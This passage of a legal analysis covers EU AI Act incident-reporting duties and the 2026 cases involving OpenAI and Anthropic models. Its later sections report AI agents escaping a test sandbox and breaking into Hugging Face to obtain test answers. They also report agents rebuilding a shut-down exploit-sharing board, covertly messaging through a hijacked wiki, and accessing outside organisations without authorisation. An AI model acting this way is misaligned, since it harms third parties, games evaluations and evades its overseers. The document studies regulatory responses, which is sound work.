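The rule is less clear when an employer gives all its staff a general assistant and a few people in the personnel department use it to compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. It also doubts that the rule suits an agent that starts screening applicants on its own initiative while pursuing a broader task, since nobody has decided to use it for recruitment. A sensible test would be whether the employer knew about the screening and let it continue. Until there is guidance,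 an employer that doesn't want a provider's duties should block such uses technically, rather than only forbid them in a staff policy.

Once an employer becomes the provider, the original maker is no longer the provider of that specific system. The maker must still cooperate, which under the 2026 amendment includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access. But this duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban could have to report and investigate an incident without the maker's help. The employer might still invoke Article 25(4), which contains no such opt-out, although CERRE considers it unclear how the two rules interact.

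### When the AI Office receives the report

The 2026 amendment changed who receives some reports. Under the new text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises the provider if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act. Providers of high-risk systems in either category send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office by the same deadlines.

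If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office. A software firm that built a competing agent on the same model would report to a national authority. An employer that turned OpenAI's general agent into a recruitment tool would become the tool's provider and would also report to a national authority. The text does not address agents that switch between their maker's model and a competitor's, and the rule is harder to apply to them.

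Even where the same company makes both the model and the system, national authorities keep four kinds of system:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure under point 2 of Annex III;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, as far as Article 74(6) covers them;
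- systems used in the administration of justice under point 8 of Annex III.

The Council of the EU says these exceptions exist mainly because sectoral supervision is already in place. The exceptions do not apply to very large platforms and search engines.

The AI Office must forward the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. If an agent from a company based in Ireland discriminates against job applicants in Poland, the AI Office forwards the report to the Irish authority. The Polish authority should still learn of the incident from the employer, because deployers outside the provider's group remain under national supervision and must notify the authorities themselves.

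### Overlapping reports

Other EU laws may require reports about the same event, often from a different company:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm | Major IT incident | First notice 4 hours after classification as major and at most 24 hours after discovery; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the update | Financial supervisor |
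| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential or important entity | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | Cybersecurity response team or competent authority |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Company that controls the personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after discovery, where feasible | Data protection authority |
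| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | Death, serious deterioration in health or serious public health threat | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat | National device authority |

Consider a bank that uses a credit-scoring agent bought from a software firm. During the night, the agent sends 60,000 loan files to the wrong customers and corrupts the bank's loan system. The bank would then face this timetable:

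- **Monday 6 March, 09:00.** Staff discover the problem. The 72 hours under the GDPR and the 24-hour outer limit under DORA begin.
- **Monday, 13:00.** The bank classifies the incident as major, so its first DORA notice is due by 17:00. It sends the notice at 16:00.
- **Wednesday, 15:00.** The logs show that the agent has also refused thousands of loans because of applicants' postcodes. This is probably a serious incident under the AI Act, and the bank has until 15:00 on Thursday to tell the software firm.
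- **Thursday, 09:00.** The notification to the data protection authority is due.
- **Thursday, 16:00.** The DORA update is due. The final report follows within a month of the update.
- **Thursday 23 March.** The software firm's report on the discrimination is due, counting from the bank's discovery on 8 March.

The bank therefore sends several reports before the software firm has to send one. Special rules for financial institutions let the bank satisfy the AI Act's monitoring duty by following its existing governance rules. Those special rules mention only monitoring, so the bank should still inform the software firm. Under Article 74(6), the bank's financial supervisor will usually also be the market surveillance authority for the agent, so it could receive both the DORA notices and the software firm's report.

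Some agents outside Article 73 fall under other reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This duty could cover a coding agent that attackers hijack, but not one that deletes a database by mistake.

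Schnurr also argues that the EU's general market surveillance regulation requires providers of any AI system to inform authorities if they have reason to believe it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This argument is open to challenge because the regulation limits that duty to products covered by a list of EU laws drawn up before the AI Act existed.

### Does Article 73(9) exempt too much?

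The software firm must report the postcode discrimination on any reading. Its duty to report the corrupted loan records is less clear. If they amount to serious harm, the wording of Article 73(9) requires the firm to report them too, because the exemption covers only "providers that are subject to" equivalent duties, and DORA usually binds only the bank.

The European Commission's draft omits the word "providers" when it paraphrases the rule, and instead makes the test whether the AI system is subject to equivalent duties. As a result, it exempts whole sectors, such as electricity and water, from every report except those on fundamental rights.

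This reading would avoid a second report from a software supplier, which may seem redundant when the grid operator has already reported the power cut under NIS2. Some suppliers, such as cloud companies, are subject to NIS2 themselves and may qualify for the exemption under the Act's own wording.

Even so, the draft probably reads the exemption too broadly. The similar exemption for medical devices, in Article 73(10), applies to systems that are devices or their safety components, whoever provides them. So the legislators knew how to exempt a type of system, but in Article 73(9) they referred to the provider's duties instead. Article 73(3) also sets a special two-day deadline for disruptions of critical infrastructure. On the Commission's reading, that deadline would hardly ever apply to the agents that help run power grids and waterworks.

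The reports also serve different purposes. A grid operator reports one power cut to a cybersecurity team, while the agent's provider may know that 30 other operators use the same version. Article 73 is meant to reveal this kind of pattern. Until a court or the final guidance settles the matter, a provider with no equivalent duty should plan to report all serious incidents.

Companies can still face double reporting. The draft says that makers of lifts and toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and their sector's law. The Commission asked for examples of such overlaps in its 2025 consultation. AFME's proposed wording on DORA would remove more than duplicate reports. It would also exempt the software firm in the bank example from reporting the corrupted records under the AI Act, although the firm doesn't have to report them under DORA. The draft leaves the details of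 overlaps to later guidance.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports, which would reduce paperwork. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. A company would submit its information once, and the portal would pass it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk.

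The entry point was proposed in a separate bill, and the 2026 amendment did not create it. That bill left out Article 73, so even with the entry point, the software firm would have to send its AI Act report separately.

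## Incidents caused by general-purpose models, and the first cases of 2026

Article 55 contains the duty that matters now for most agents, because it applies whatever the agent is used for, as long as the agent runs on a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

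### What the provider of a model must report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must do so "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) does not set a deadline in days.

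It also relies on a definition that does not quite fit models. As DLA Piper quotes it, Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system", so read literally it might not cover the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The gap matters less for agents, because an agent is an AI system even when it runs inside a laboratory.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat incident reporting as a duty attached to the model. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, supplies a working test. Under its Commitment 9, signatories look at whether their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following harms:

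| Harm | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

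The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches matters most for agents that break into other companies' computers. But the Code is voluntary and cannot add a fifth kind of harm to the Act. A signatory that ignores the deadline has broken its commitment and loses a convenient way to show that it complies with Article 55. The AI Office would still have to show that the signatory infringed the Act itself before fining it for not reporting.

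The Code also covers some events that did no harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code's rules on identifying risks and on updating safety documents mention "near misses", a term absent from the Act. A signatory may therefore have to reassess its safeguards after an escape it does not have to report.

### Four incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and were taking an internal test of hacking ability. They escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to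 get the answers to the test.

OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office, but the exact date is uncertain. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. By that account, OpenAI first notified the Commission before 21 July, and possibly before Hugging Face's own announcement. The formal report may have come later.

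Whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline depends on when it learned of its agents' role in the break-in. If it learned only from the announcement on 16 July, a report by 21 July was in time. OpenAI did have some earlier warning signs. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describes how it discovered and shut down a message board that its agents had built for sharing exploits, and how a model rebuilt the board within two days. However, finding the board does not necessarily mean that OpenAI knew about the break-in.

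By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed a similar case, in which one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission official's statement shows that Anthropic told the Commission, but not whether it filed a formal report under Article 55.

In the next case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts. On 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend.

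Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a report about it, and Hennis's analysis also assumes that OpenAI reported it. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki incident. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents. Its earlier article quoted the same remark by Regnier, that reporting is "not just a tick-box", so the other outlets may have attached his confirmation to the wrong incident.

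Independent researchers also uncovered the fourth case. In September, they reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

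On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. This should help with events that the Act does not clearly cover, but as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Outsiders discovered the two incidents that OpenAI did not report, so neither the public nor the AI Office can tell how many others there were.

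### Did these incidents cause a listed harm?

Even if the Act applies to models in testing, an incident counts as serious only if it causes one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and none of the four cases clearly did.

The agents reached "a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials" at Hugging Face, according to the company, as quoted by IAPP. They stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Even if the platform counted as critical infrastructure, there is no sign of an irreversible disruption. The cost of replacing credentials and investigating the break-in is a financial loss rather than obvious damage to property.

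The best argument that the incident caused a listed harm is that the datasets may have contained personal data, in which case unauthorised access could infringe obligations that protect privacy. The Commission's large-scale test might exclude such an infringement, but it comes from draft guidance on high-risk systems and need not apply here. Without knowing what the datasets contained, one cannot say that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. The answer is much clearer under the Code, because an intrusion into another company's production systems is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading.

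In Anthropic's case too, the seriousness of the harm depends on what the model read, changed or disabled at each of the three organisations, since access alone is not enough. A breach of a hospital's patient database, for example, would do far more harm than a breach of a software company's test server. If the breaches were serious, the Code would have required Anthropic to report them within five days of learning of them.

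The wiki is the weakest case. Hennis finds it hard to place the incident under any of the four harms. If the site had cost €400 and its owner paid €50 to have the posts removed, the cost would be 12.5% of the price, above the 5% floor for property damage in the Commission's draft. But scale and monetary value also matter under the draft, and €50 is hardly serious harm. Filling an abandoned website with messages does not look like a serious cybersecurity breach either, unless the agents had to defeat its security to do so.

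Whether the RubyGems incident was reportable depends on disputed facts. If the agents only downloaded public packages, there was nothing to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, that would be a near miss. If they had altered packages that many companies install, the damage could have spread far beyond the registry, and OpenAI would have had to check for harm among those companies as well.

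Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company interprets "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. On the facts known so far, that interpretation is defensible for the wiki case and for the RubyGems incident as OpenAI describes it. But OpenAI makes this judgement alone, using logs that nobody outside the company can see.

The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois have a similar weakness. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the laws' four incident categories require actual harm. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face incident meets this test. They argue that reporting should depend on whether an event gives authorities new information about a model's capabilities or a company's security. An escape from a test environment would be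 reportable on that basis even if the agents did no damage.

### Does the Act cover models that are still being tested?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market.

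Küsters therefore concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have made the same objection to the AI Office's inquiries. Barry Scannell, a technology partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Act "is not enough to regulate frontier AI models".

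The exemption in Article 2(8) is a strong defence for a model that has never been on sale, but one of the two models involved at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out. DW dates the launch of GPT-5.6 to earlier in July. If OpenAI ran the test after the launch, the exemption does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but under the Code, it is enough that a model's involvement led to the harm, even indirectly. OpenAI's position is considerably better if the test came before the launch.

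This may be why the Hugging Face case is a poor guide to later ones. In their *Lawfare* article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's text supports this distinction, because if the next agent to escape runs only on an unreleased model, the AI Office will have no released product to rely on.

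The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a partial solution to this problem. They treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, before and after its release, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale could count as being on the market. This would not cover an unreleased model that a company had trained from scratch.

The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might itself count as placing it on the market. It intends to decide case by case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model escapes the Act because they keep it in-house. Recital 97 gives this view some support. It excludes a company's own model from the rules if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product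 or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

That argument works well for a model that a laboratory's engineers use every day to build its products, but less well for one being tested. Almost any safety test is essential to the product that follows, so if being essential were enough to place a model on the market, the exemption for testing would cover very little. A recital cannot have that effect, because it can help interpret an article but not override it.

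Others focus on the escape itself. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Article 2(8)'s exemption for pre-market research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But an accidental break-in does not fit the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data outside a laboratory.

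A better version of Uuk's argument is that Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and that attacking another company's servers is no longer testing. This is plausible, but it removes only one of the two obstacles, because Article 55 still binds only providers of models on the market. For the same reason, it isn't enough that an escape affects the EU market, since a model can damage a European company without anyone having supplied it in the EU.

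Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption covers agents that break out of their tests. As a quicker remedy, Küsters proposes that the Commission explain, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents during pre-market testing. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights. Guidance could set up a voluntary reporting channel, but if the exemption applies, only an amendment could make these reports compulsory.

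### How the AI Office has responded

The AI Office first sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 29 August 2026. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received them. In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Security includes whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

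OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the break-ins themselves to October. Those requests were for more detail on the breaches and on whether any EU-based organisations were affected.

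In November, the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about numbers is sensible after the wiki and RubyGems incidents, because the AI Office cannot assess a company's reporting without knowing what the company left out.

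On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that refuses. Scannell understated these powers in telling MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Scannell makes a stronger practical point that a model may remain available on the internet after its withdrawal from the EU.

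The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three civil society organisations, want the AI Office to use all of these powers. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined their open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The letter calls for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their models. Verification would address the weakness in incident reporting more directly than higher fines, because a company can be fined for failing to report an incident only if somebody discovers the incident.

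All four incidents took place before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although the duty to report already applied. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission could reply that a company that still had not filed a required report after 2 August was continuing to break the rule.

However, the Commission could investigate without relying on the reporting duty. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. This gives the Commission a firmer basis than Article 55(1)(c) for examining what happens inside a laboratory, and the Commission would not have to prove a listed harm. OpenAI and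 Anthropic could still invoke the testing exemption, but they would have to explain why the Act mentions risks from development if it does not apply to anything that happens before release.
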